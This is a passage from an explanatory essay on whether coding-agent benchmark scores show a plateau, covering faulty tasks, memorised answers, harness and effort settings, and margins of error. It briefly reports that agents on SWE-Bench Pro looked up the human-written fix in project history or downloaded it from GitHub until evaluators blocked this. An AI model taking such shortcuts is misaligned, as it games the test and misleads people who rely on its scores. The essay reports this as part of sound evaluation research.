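As scores on Verified approached the maximum, developers and testers moved to other benchmarks. One was SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks cover Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python. OpenAI reports that the best score on these tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, a 13-fold increase in the odds of solving a task. In July 2026, SWE-Bench Pro still separated models that had nearly equal scores on Verified. Kaliaperumal lists Claude Fable 5 at 80.0 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6 per cent on Pro, compared with 95.0 and 96.2 per cent on Verified.

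Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they complete from a computer's command line, and its designers have replaced those tasks with harder ones more than once. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 per cent on version 2.1 in July. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported results for version 4.0, on which Sol scored 37.3 per cent and its successor Astra 57.9. Sol was the same model in both months, so its score fell by 51.5 points only because the test was harder. Astra's gain over Sol on version 4.0 was 20.6 points, more than the 11.2 points that separated Sol from a perfect score on version 2.1. Scores for Anthropic's models on version 4.0 also rose, from 44.5 per cent for Fable 5 to 55.8 for Fable 5.1.

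DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in five programming languages. Datacurve wrote new problems for real repositories and never submitted the solutions to those projects, so the answers should not be in a model's training data. One task is to add a third number to the slicing syntax of a small programming language, so that a user can take every second item of a list. Solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-Bench Pro, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. According to the research institute Epoch AI, hand-written checks grade what the program does instead of requiring one specific implementation, and each model attempts the full set four times.

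GPT-5.5 led the early DeepSWE results with 70 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 58. On version 1.1, in September 2026, OpenAI reported 74.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 72.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, 73.8. The top score has barely moved since GPT-5.5, and DeepSWE hardly separates the leading models. These results alone would suggest a plateau, with every leading company just below 75 per cent. But in the same table, Astra scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 19.1.

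ProgramBench, which researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released in May 2026, tests whether agents can write whole programs rather than change existing code. An agent receives a program it can run and its documentation, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 targets range from ffmpeg, a large package for processing audio and video, down to a small tool that runs a command whenever a file changes. At first no model fully reproduced any program. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95 per cent of the tests for 3 per cent of the programs, and Opus 4.6 did so for 2.5 per cent, a difference of one program. Scores this close to zero distinguish models as poorly as scores near the maximum.

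### A cluster below 87 per cent

Coding agents also do work other than programming, and scores on one such test rose steeply and then clustered. Lin, Low and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, gave agents clinical trial protocols, PDFs with a median length of 122 pages. One task was to find the schedule of activities, a table of the examinations and treatments at each visit, and copy it into structured data. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the true entries that it found, so it gives partial credit, unlike a pass rate.

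Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 54.7 per cent. Opus 4.8 scored 81.4 per cent, and Opus 5, released in July, scored 86.0 per cent. The other leading models released since July scored close to Opus 5, with 83.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 83.9 for Kimi K3 and 86.8 for GPT-6 Astra.

This cluster is weak evidence of a plateau. It contains models from three companies over about two months, so it mostly compares competitors. Astra is the only model that succeeds another from the same developer, and it scored 3.1 points higher than its predecessor, Sol. The task also has only 37 documents.

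Another possibility is that flaws in the reference answers limit the scores. Even a perfect agent would score below 100 if the experts who prepared those answers made mistakes or had to choose between equally good readings of a table. Results on another of the study's tasks, copying out the rules on who may join a trial, could suggest such a limit. Seven leading agents, including February's Opus 4.6 and September's Astra, all scored between 86.4 and 87.8 per cent on that task, and it would be odd for models of such different ages to reach the same limit of ability.

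But many of the failures Lin and colleagues found are plain errors. Agents changed a number in 308 of the copied rules and a comparison sign in 167, for example turning "at least 100 metres" into "more than 100 metres". In the schedules, the most common error was a mark in the wrong cell, often because the agent misread a merged cell and shifted everything after it. These counts pool all nine agents, including weak ones, so they don't show how many of the 13 points the leading agents lost could be recovered. A second group of experts could copy the same tables to settle the question. If their work also scored about 87 per cent against the reference answers, the leading models would have reached the benchmark's ceiling.

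Better instructions can also raise scores without a new model. Lin and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, written guidance on each task and a procedure for checking its work. Its score on the schedules rose from 32.5 to 75.1 per cent. That is still below the leading models' scores, but it means that flat scores between releases do not necessarily show the most that existing models can do.

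### Renewed progress or new training targets

Coding benchmarks now go through a regular cycle in which scores rise and bunch together near the top, testers switch to a harder benchmark, and scores start low again. Kaliaperumal estimates that GLUE, an early language test, separated models for about two years and MMLU, a test of knowledge, for about four, and expects SWE-bench Verified to do so for about two. SWE-Bench Pro has had even less time. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, has already replaced it with DeepSWE in its indices, and OpenAI's September results for Astra include neither Verified nor Pro. Scores on the newest tests again have room to rise. On Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench, which also checks whether new code follows a project's conventions, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 39.3 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8.

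Part of this renewal is automatic, because designers choose tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new benchmark start low and almost any improvement shows. The cycle is consistent with models continuing to improve and approaching the maximum score on each test, but also with developers training their models for whichever test has become popular, with less benefit elsewhere.

There is some evidence that developers train models for the benchmarks. Kaliaperumal writes that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, openly aimed its training at the agentic benchmarks. Outside coding, Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, but only tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5 on Witness, an independent set of similar puzzles. Google's Flash models show a sharper contrast. From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the score on DeepSWE rose from 5 to 73.8 per cent, while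 the score on Verified, in Vals AI's runs, rose from 75 to 80 per cent. DeepSWE changed version in between and the settings may have differed, but a general improvement in programming should have raised both scores substantially.

From OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the odds of solving a task on SWE-bench Verified rose 5.3-fold, but the score on DeepSWE rose only from 70 to 72.7 per cent. The jump on Verified in the summer of 2026 may therefore be largely due to something specific to that benchmark.

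Tests that appear after a model's release are better evidence, because the developer can't have trained the model on them. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) describes one that researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities published in autumn 2026. They searched 37,463 requests to coding agents for cases where the user had struggled, for example by rephrasing a request several times or undoing the agent's changes by hand. From these they made 273 tasks with 2,331 hidden requirements. GPT-6 Astra met 69.9 per cent of the requirements on average, but met all of a task's requirements only 26.4 per cent of the time. One of Alibaba's own models came third.

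The two most recent steps in the table below can be compared across several tests.

| Step | Benchmark | Pass rate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% to 97.0% | 4.2 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | DeepSWE (different versions) | 58% to 73.7% | 2.0 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Alibaba's test | 10.3% to 18.3% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% to 57.9% | 2.3 |
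| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | DeepSWE 1.1 | 72.7% to 74.1% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Alibaba's test | 14.3% to 26.4% | 2.1 |

On Alibaba's test, Opus 5 and Astra each had roughly double their predecessors' odds of success. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have prepared for this test, although both could have trained on similar requests. Opus 5's odds rose by about twice that multiple on Verified, which suggests that its jump there overstated a real improvement. Astra's multiple was similar on Terminal-Bench but far lower on DeepSWE, so its flat DeepSWE score probably reflects that benchmark more than the model. A doubling of the odds in a single release is hard to reconcile with a plateau in the summer of 2026, but the evidence comes from one test and two pairs of models.

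Even the best models remain far from reliable on unfamiliar code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a test on private code licensed from companies, in which Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8 per cent. The test has only ten tasks, and they may be harder than those in Verified. It is also new, so there are no earlier scores to show whether models are improving on such work.

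## Faulty tasks and memorised answers

Benchmark scores may stop rising because of problems with the tasks rather than the models. In the six months to February 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI, which had built the task set, reviewed the tasks that models still failed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of them had tests that rejected correct code, which hides progress because a better model still fails them. OpenAI also found that every model it examined could recite details of some tasks or their solutions, and such memorisation can raise scores without any improvement in coding ability.

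### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI reviewed the 138 of the 500 tasks that o3, one of its reasoning models, did not consistently solve in 64 separate runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks, or about 82. That percentage applies only to the tasks o3 had trouble with.

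The most common fault, found in 49 tasks, was a test that was too narrow because it required details of the solution that the issue never mentioned. In the task pylint-4551, a user asks for a change to pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. The user wants it to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, but the name does not appear in the issue. A model that writes an equally good helper with a different name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

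The tests for another 26 tasks were too wide, because they checked for things the model had not been asked to do. One example, sympy-18199, concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds whole numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder after division by p. A user reported that it missed the answer 0. For example, 0 to the fifth power and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17, but the function did not return 0. The original pull request fixed this bug and two other issues, and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The task description covers only the missing 0, but the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the bug described but failed the tests for the other two.

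The remaining seven or so tasks had various other faults. OpenAI's reviewers in 2024 had thrown out more than two-thirds of the tasks they looked at, so it is surprising that so many faulty ones survived. Olivia Watkins, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* that they survived because a fault is much harder to see in the abstract than when a reviewer can compare a strong model's best attempt with the tests. She believed that the 2026 reviewers had such attempts. Having them probably made the second review more accurate, but it may also have made it harsher, since a reviewer who knows that a strong model failed has a reason to suspect the task.

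### How a lower ceiling changes the trend

If no model could solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest attainable score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. A model at 80.9 per cent could then gain only 2.7 percentage points more. The figures below show the effect on the trend. They are calculations from published scores, not results that OpenAI reported.

If the ceiling is c instead of 100 per cent, the odds of success for a score s become

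odds = s / (c − s)

GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent in August 2024, GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent in August 2025, and an earlier score of 80.9 per cent was still the best in February 2026. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, the odds (the score divided by its distance from the ceiling) rise from 0.50 to 2.98 to 4.24. They grow 6-fold in the first year and 1.4-fold in the following half-year, or only 2-fold a year. With a ceiling of 83.6 per cent, the odds rise from 0.66 to 8.6 to 30. They then grow 13-fold in the first year and 3.5-fold in the half-year, or about 12-fold a year, so the slowdown almost disappears.

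| Assumed ceiling | Growth in odds, year to August 2025 | Growth in odds, next half-year | Half-year growth as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 85% | 11.6 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 83.6% | 13.1 | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| 82% | 15.5 | 7.0 | 48.6 |

The last column depends heavily on the assumed ceiling, because 80.9 per cent is so close to it. Raising the ceiling from 83.6 to 85 per cent, a difference of seven tasks, brings back a clear slowdown. Lowering it to 82 per cent turns steady growth into a threefold acceleration in a few months, which is not credible.

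An earlier estimate put the ceiling higher. In 2025 Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave an error rate of about 6 per cent for the whole benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised it to 10 per cent. They settled on 5 to 10 per cent, which implies a ceiling of 90 to 95 per cent. Progress still slows sharply in the table's rows for those ceilings. The host of the Latent Space interview said that SWE-bench's original creators also placed the ceiling between 87 and 95 per cent.

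OpenAI's figure is based on more tasks and more reviewers per task. But Brand and Denain deliberately applied a strict standard to get an upper bound, and found faults in only 35 per cent of their hard tasks, compared with 59.4 per cent in OpenAI's review. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but still cites the estimate of 5 to 10 per cent beside the label.

Evidence from project maintainers also suggests that wrongful rejections were less common. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether maintainers would accept AI-written patches, including 31 that had failed the automatic tests. Those 31 patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid work on just one of them. However, METR did not pick the patches at random, and they came from only three projects. Even a random sample of this size would be compatible with a rate as high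 as 19 per cent. METR also counted the issues where tests rejected valid work, which can be fewer than the issues with faulty tests, because a patch that fails a faulty test may also be wrong in other ways.

Later models scored above 83.6 per cent, which is the strongest evidence that it was not a ceiling. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, wrote on Hacker News in response to OpenAI's audit that the benchmark was saturated at 93.9 per cent, a score he credited to Anthropic, and that anyone below that still had room to improve. Claude Opus 5 later reached 97.0 per cent in Vals AI's runs, leaving 15 tasks unsolved. It therefore solved at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI called faulty, so most of the tasks OpenAI described as "extremely difficult or impossible" were possible. A model can sometimes guess the function name that a project's programmers would choose, or remember it.

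The three scores are not strictly comparable either. GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent with a harness called Agentless, but 23 per cent with SWE-Agent. Starting from 23 per cent would make growth in the first year 23-fold instead of 13-fold. GPT-5's score covers only 477 of the 500 tasks, according to Epoch AI. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set would be 71.5 per cent, and growth against the 83.6 per cent ceiling would be 9-fold in the year and 5-fold in the half-year. Growth within the half-year was also uneven, because Claude Opus 4.5 had achieved the whole gain by November 2025.

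Faulty tasks could therefore account for the whole slowdown, but this doesn't prove that they did. Scoring GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in the same harness on only the other 418 tasks would test this directly.

### Answers the models already had

That check would still have to deal with contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI first noticed it in its own model. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so researchers read the reasoning it wrote while solving them. In the task django-14725, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. It was added in 4.1, and the model had apparently learned this from the release notes.

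OpenAI then built an automated procedure to measure the extent of the problem. For each task in the benchmark, it gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, human solution and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get the same information from another model (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview), and could change its questions and instructions between turns. After every turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information the answer contained. If the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

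All three models reproduced details of the fixes. Given a fragment of an issue about database queries in Django's login code, GPT-5.2 named the right class and method and reproduced the condition the human fix had introduced. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy and quoted the comment above it word for word. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue, the exact pattern the fix used to check usernames, and the line numbers of the change.

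The Gemini example is more convincing than the GPT-5.2 one. The fragment shown to GPT-5.2 said that the code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and any competent programmer could guess most of the fix from that. Guessing can't explain how Gemini knew the line numbers. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recite, and a model that can recite a fix may not have needed its memory to solve the task. But OpenAI says it found evidence that models succeed more often on problems they saw in training.

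Memorised answers help most on the faulty tasks, because their solutions depend on something the issue leaves out. The 31 faulty tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, slightly more than the entire 6-point rise in the best score over the half-year. Suppose that Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9 per cent, had also solved 31 faulty tasks from memory and that GPT-5 had solved none. Each would then have solved about 374 sound tasks, which would mean no progress between them. This is an extreme assumption, since GPT-5 had probably seen some answers too. But it shows that the same two scores are consistent with either no progress or the 12-fold yearly growth calculated above, depending on which faulty tasks the models solved.

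Watkins said it was hard to know where the real ceiling lay, but that without contamination, models might already have reached it. Later results make this harder to judge, because Opus 5 solved at least 67 faulty tasks and could have done so either by guessing well how a project's programmers work, which is a useful skill, or by better recalling their code.

Press (2026) rejected the contamination argument in a June post. He wrote that the models had not memorised the answers, because scores on SWE-bench and ProgramBench started near zero even though both draw on public material. This is a fair reply to the claim that public code alone makes a benchmark worthless. About half of the tasks in Verified come from issues dating from 2020 or earlier, yet Claude 2 could solve only 2 per cent of the original benchmark in 2023. The argument is weaker for later models, which developers trained after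 the benchmark and discussions of it had spread across the internet. Contamination could also matter here without producing a high score, by adding a few points between one release and the next.

An agent can also find an answer during the test. CAIS discovered that agents working on SWE-Bench Pro could look up the human-written fix in the project's history or download it from GitHub, so it removed the history and blocked GitHub before running its own comparison.

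### The same problems in SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for Verified, partly because it had questioned models and found fewer and milder cases of contamination with Pro. No model could reproduce a complete human solution word for word. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July after an audit found problems with Pro's tests.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and marked 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each of the 286 with access to the project's code, so they could run the tests and check whether nearby code resolved an apparent ambiguity. A researcher made the final decision on each task after several such investigations. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and formed a judgement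 before seeing the filter's analysis. The agent reviews identified 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), and the engineers' reviews identified 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

It sorted the faults into four types. The first two, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, correspond to the narrow and wide tests in the February audit. Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. Low-coverage tests check too little of what the task asks for, so an incomplete solution can pass.

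*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had warned of such faults the day after OpenAI's February announcement. It examined 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, requires that users be able to register with an invitation alone, without an email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so code that still requires one can pass. In another task, from a program called flipt, the tests preserve a bug. They check whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4 and require the answer "false", so an agent that implements the feature correctly fails.

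Low-coverage tests raise scores, whereas strict ones lower them. OpenAI's two reviews differed most on low coverage, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks and the agents in only 4.1 per cent. The true share may be higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tests that pass bad code produce few failures to examine.

The two kinds of error do not simply cancel out. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, compared its grader with SWE-Bench Pro's in May 2026. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24 per cent of the solutions judged correct and accepted 8.5 per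 cent of those judged wrong. The figures for DeepSWE were 1.1 and 0.3 per cent.

If those rates held for every model, the published pass rate would be

published rate = 0.76 × true success rate + 0.085 × true failure rate

A model that truly solved 60 per cent of the tasks would score 49 per cent, and one that solved 80 per cent would score 62.5. The measured gain would be 13.5 points instead of 20, and the odds of solving a task would appear to grow 1.7-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Wrong acceptances raise the scores of weak models most, because weak models submit more bad patches, while wrong rejections lower the scores of strong models most. Both errors make successive models look more alike, so a series of small gains on such a benchmark may reflect larger real ones.

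The formula can't be exact, though, because it allows no score above 76 per cent and the best published score on SWE-Bench Pro is 80.3. OpenAI's own count implies a similar limit, about 75 per cent, if the engineers were right about the 249 broken tasks and only those of them with low-coverage tests were solvable. The top-scoring model has therefore passed at least 35 tasks that the engineers considered unfair. As on Verified, an unfair task can still be solved, and the scores alone don't show whether the model guessed well or remembered the answer.

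### Auditors with an interest in the result

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audits. In February this looked harmless, because OpenAI was endorsing a test on which its models were well behind, as the Latent Space host noted. The July audit was more conveniently timed. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates it to 8 July, the week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. That model scored 64.6 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, about 15 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Faulty tests can narrow the gap between two models, but they don't easily create one that large, so the audit explains little of Sol's deficit.

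Other people's findings nevertheless support the main claim about SWE-Bench Pro. A commenter on the February post had audited the whole benchmark and judged 15 to 24 per cent of its tasks unsolvable, because the issue was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. The commenter reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. OpenAI's reviews found 23 to 25 per cent of tasks unfair, near the top of that range, excluding low-coverage tasks, which a model can pass. Datacurve's figure for rejected solutions is similar, although Datacurve has its own benchmark to promote and measured patches instead of tasks. The estimates for Verified agree less closely. OpenAI's audit implies that 16 per cent of the tasks are faulty, while Brand and Denain's highest estimate was 10 per cent.

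## Test set-up, effort settings and chance

Even when a benchmark's tasks are sound, models of similar ability can get different published scores. Vals AI reported a score of 97.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran its successor, Opus 5.5, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness with no internet access, and it solved about 93 per cent of the 492 tasks they could use. The apparent drop of four points probably comes from the way the two teams ran the test, because the models did about equally well when Liu and Han ran both three times in Claude Code on the 45 hardest tasks. Opus 5 solved 36, 35 and 35, and Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36.

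### What a different harness changes

A harness supplies a model's tools and instructions and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. Unlike most earlier researchers, they also reran models in the same harness with nothing changed, which shows how much scores vary by chance.

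Switching harnesses typically changed the pass-or-fail result on 13 per cent of the 45 hardest tasks. Rerunning the tasks with nothing changed also altered 13 per cent of results, while switching models altered 26 per cent. The harnesses' average scores across the seven models differed by no more than 1.5 points.

Larger effects appeared only with particular models. Qwen3.8-27B solved 78 to 79 per cent of the easier tasks in two of the harnesses but 70 per cent in OpenCode, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When Qwen's answer reached the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue but OpenCode did not, and 34 of Qwen's attempts in OpenCode ended there. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

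In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro with 642 tasks. Across three harnesses, scores differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, a weaker model.

An effect of a few points is small compared with several years of progress. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores in mini-SWE-agent rose by 24 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, while Opus 4.5's score varied by only about 4 points across three harnesses. But a difference of about 4 points is as much as many single releases gain. The harness can also determine whether a release appears to gain anything. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on CORE-Bench v1.1 in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). In this benchmark, agents must reproduce the computations behind scientific papers.

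| Harness | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% | 0 |
| Claude Code | 89.7% | 92.3% | 2.6 |
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% | 17.9 |

The benchmark has 39 tasks, so the gain in Claude Code is only one task. In OpenCode, Opus 4.5 ran with extended reasoning and Opus 4.6 without it, which may have hidden an improvement. Even so, a reader who saw only one row could conclude, depending on the row, that progress had stopped or that it had been rapid.

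A harness can also change the gap between a company's large and small models. CAIS tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-Bench Pro. In a harness with only a command line, the large model led by 13.1 points (50.5 to 37.4 per cent). In OpenAI's own Codex harness, it led by 2.6 points (54.7 to 52.1 per cent). OpenAI had reported 57.7 per cent for the large model, so switching to Codex still left 3 points unexplained.

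The largest effects arise where a model runs short of working memory. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to seeing about 20,000 tokens at a time. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the full record of the conversation, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and intervened if the model repeated itself or stalled. Outside coding, the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at 62.7 per cent in its standard harness and 99.9 per cent in another on the same day.

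Testers also change their own harnesses. On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the harness, software environments and token limits for its runs of SWE-bench Verified, then retested key models. It reported that scores improved significantly but did not say by how much, and its default chart now leaves out the older results. A chart combining both sets of results would have shown a jump in February unrelated to new models. *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (gu-log, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68 per cent in Epoch's harness and 76.3 per cent in OpenAI's tests, but does not make clear whether the 68 per cent predates the upgrade.

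The grader can change too. When Snorkel AI (2026) replaced the single AI judge on Senior SWE-Bench with a panel of two models, scores fell by around 4 per cent on average.

### Effort, time limits and extra attempts

Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in Codex at four effort levels on CORE-Bench v1.1 and on 19 tasks from other scientific fields.

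| Effort | CORE-Bench v1.1 | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 92.3% | 84.2% |
| Medium | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| High | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| Extra high | 97.4% | 100% |

Raising the effort setting from lowest to highest increased the same model's score by 5 points on one set of tasks and 16 on the other. These gains represent only two and three more tasks solved, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the score rose on both sets. A company that tested its old model at medium effort and its new one at extra high could report a gain even if the new model were no better, and the extra reasoning would cost more.

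More reasoning doesn't help in every harness. When Liu and Han turned reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. Those small gains amount to one or two of the 45 tasks and could be chance.

Time limits can lower slow models' scores. Dan and colleagues gave each attempt 50 minutes and then graded whatever patch existed. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of the 642 tasks, but 65 of its unfinished patches passed anyway. If the other 13 had also passed with more time, Gemini's score would have risen from 94.9 to 96.9 per cent, the same as GPT-6 Astra's. CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task in its own runs on SWE-Bench Pro.

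A score also depends on the number of attempts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran an open model called DeepSWE-preview ten times on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9 per cent when one success in five attempts was enough, and 15.5 per cent when all five attempts had to succeed. The 52.9 per cent is an upper limit for a system that makes five attempts and submits one, because it has to pick the right patch without seeing the grading tests. Still, comparing one model's single attempts with another's best of five could create a gap of many percentage points.

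Safety filters can lower a score. If a filter sends 5 per cent of tasks to an older model that is 30 percentage points less likely to solve them, the newer model's score falls by 1.5 points, which could hide most of a small gain.

### Memory, processors and missing tasks

The limits of the computer on which an agent runs code affect the agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's servers shut down any task that exceeded this amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's servers allowed short peaks.

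Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one harness under six levels of resources, from the strict maximum to no limit. The runs with no limit scored 6 points higher than those under the strict maximum. Up to three times the recommended resources, crashes fell from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent of tasks, but the score barely changed because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources must have helped the agent solve problems as well as preventing crashes.

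A memory limit can change which of two models scores higher. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the installation fails before the model has written any code. Other models write the code for the mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources, and the effect there was smaller. Anthropic ran 227 of them ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. The company also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because its servers were busier at some hours, but did not measure this. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. CAIS documented its set-up, which gave every task 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory.

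Evaluators sometimes leave out some of a benchmark's tasks. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical problems, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Epoch leaves out 16 tasks in its own runs and calculates that this could shift a score by at most 3.2 points. The actual effect is probably tiny, since removing the same tasks from GPT-5 Mini's result on another leaderboard changes it from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent.

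### The margin of error on 500 tasks

A benchmark is a sample of the work a model might do, and another sample of similar tasks would give a slightly different score. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80 per cent on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, or 2.5 points, and the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 5 points. On this calculation, two equally good models could score 80 and 84 per cent by chance.

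That margin assumes that the two models' results are independent. Two independent models at 80 per cent would disagree on about 160 of the 500 tasks, with one passing and the other failing. In practice, both models mostly pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, so they disagree less often. Tasks with the same result for both models don't show which is better, so only the disagreements contribute to the error. If the models disagree on d of n tasks and their scores are close, the margin is about 1.96·√d/n.

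| Tasks on which the models disagree | 95% margin for the difference |
|---|---|
| 160 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 3.9 points |
| 50 | 2.8 points |
| 30 | 2.1 points |

Suppose a new model solves 33 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 17 that the old one solved. Its score is 3.2 points higher, which is within the 5-point margin but exceeds the 2.8-point margin for 50 disagreements. The gain is inconclusive from the two totals alone, but the results for each task make it fairly good evidence of progress.

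Some of the score changes described earlier fall within even the narrower margins. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, Vals AI measured a gain of 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, while the SWE-bench team measured a loss of 1.2. Both results are within a margin of 2.1 points, so they don't contradict each other, and neither shows that progress had stopped. The gain of 8.4 points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is well outside even the 5-point margin.

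Benchmarks with fewer tasks have wider margins of error. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, and even with four attempts at each, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 6 points. GPT-6 Astra's 1.4-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE is therefore compatible with a typical gain as well as with a standstill. Liu and Han calculate that a test on their 45 hard tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, so the near tie between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is weak evidence that the newer model is no better.

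### Why identical runs differ

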